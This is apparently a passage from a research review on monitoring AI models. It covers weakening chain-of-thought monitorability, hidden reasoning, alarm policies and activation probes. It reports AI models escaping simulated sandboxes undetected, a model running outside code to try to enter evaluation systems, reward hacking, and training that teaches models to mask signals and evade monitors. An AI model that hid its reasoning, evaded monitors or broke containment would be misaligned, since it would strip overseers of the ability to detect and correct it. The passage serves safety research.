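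More of a model's reasoning now happens without appearing in its text, so reading the text catches less. Lindsey gives this as a main reason why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recent incidents, including cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and computers, have added to the demand for this work. Investigators need to know what led the model to act, and the model's own account may be incomplete. The team has made monitoring for unspoken misalignment one of its two main safety applications, along with tracing unwanted behaviour back to its cause.

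The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from tests it runs before models are released. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

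Both results are about what models can do. AISI had instructed the models to leave things out, and the tests do not show how often a model hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats the same two abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. It found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. These are ordinary ways of making models more capable, so OpenAI expects monitoring written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

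Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. As 凤凰网科技 notes, this figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

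These findings strengthen the case for reading activations, but they do not show that activation monitors would have done better, because nobody in these tests ran a probe on the same attempts. A model that solves a 40-minute problem in its activations must hold a good deal of information there, but a probe can only find what its builders thought to look for. For now, it is sensible to use both sources and to check regularly, on the same recorded runs, what each one catches alone.

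### Responding to an alarm

An operator's response should depend on how strong the evidence from a signal is. A high desperation reading means at most that misconduct has become more likely, so it justifies little more than a closer look. A monitor that detects an exploit in unfinished code justifies holding the code back until it has been checked. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes between automated safeguards and human review. Many systems need both, because people are too slow to stop an agent between commands.

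OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents follows its activation probes and reviewing model with an agent that investigates the case, then another automated investigation, and finally people.

Steering is another possible response. Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted their hacking model's activations to lower its cheating score, but only when the score passed 0.5. On 64 problems, this reduced hacking from 24 answers to none. The model kept the 12 honest solutions it had found without steering and gained two more, although more of its answers ended without any code. The result is promising, but the test was small. The method also used a signal for one specific behaviour, and the odd effects of "anger" and "nervous" are a reason not to expect the same from steering with a broad emotion.

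A gentler option is to send the agent a message. If the desperation signal rises after several failed attempts, the system could remind the agent that it may report the task as impossible. No published study has tested this as a response to an alarm, but it is easy to do and does no harm if the alarm is false.

Acting on an alarm can make results worse, even when the alarm is accurate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites a case where acting on the judgements of a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 made an agent succeed less often. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 runs would fail, and the monitor flags 150 of those and 160 of the 800 that would succeed. If interrupting the flagged runs rescues 20% of the failing ones and spoils 25% of the successful ones, the operator gains 30 successes and loses 40. A trial should therefore compare final results with and without the response, as well as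 counting correct alarms.

Monitoring of internal signals also needs to be combined with ordinary security. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. A conventional security alert caught the attempt, which did no damage. Anthropic saw desperation rise in the same kind of situation, where a model repeatedly fails at an impossible task, but an alarm based on that signal would be a poor substitute for controls that block access.

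### Training that hides the signal

Anthropic warns against training a model until alarms about its emotions stop. Training it not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach it to mask them, and this habit of concealment could spread to other matters. Anthropic would rather have a model that shows its reaction to a hopeless task than one that stays composed and cheats. It suggests changing the causes instead, for example by choosing pretraining texts that show people staying steady under pressure, or by teaching the model not to associate failed tests with desperation.

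Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the reinforcement learning with their frozen monitor included in two ways, one of which made the monitor stop detecting hacks. When the monitor's flags only reduced the reward, hacking stayed low in all three runs, even after 720 steps. The monitor also still detected nearly all of a set of known hacks when the researchers ran them through the trained models. A linear probe suppressed hacking about as well. When they added the monitor's score directly to the loss, the monitor no longer detected the same known hacks by step 720, because the model's activations had changed.
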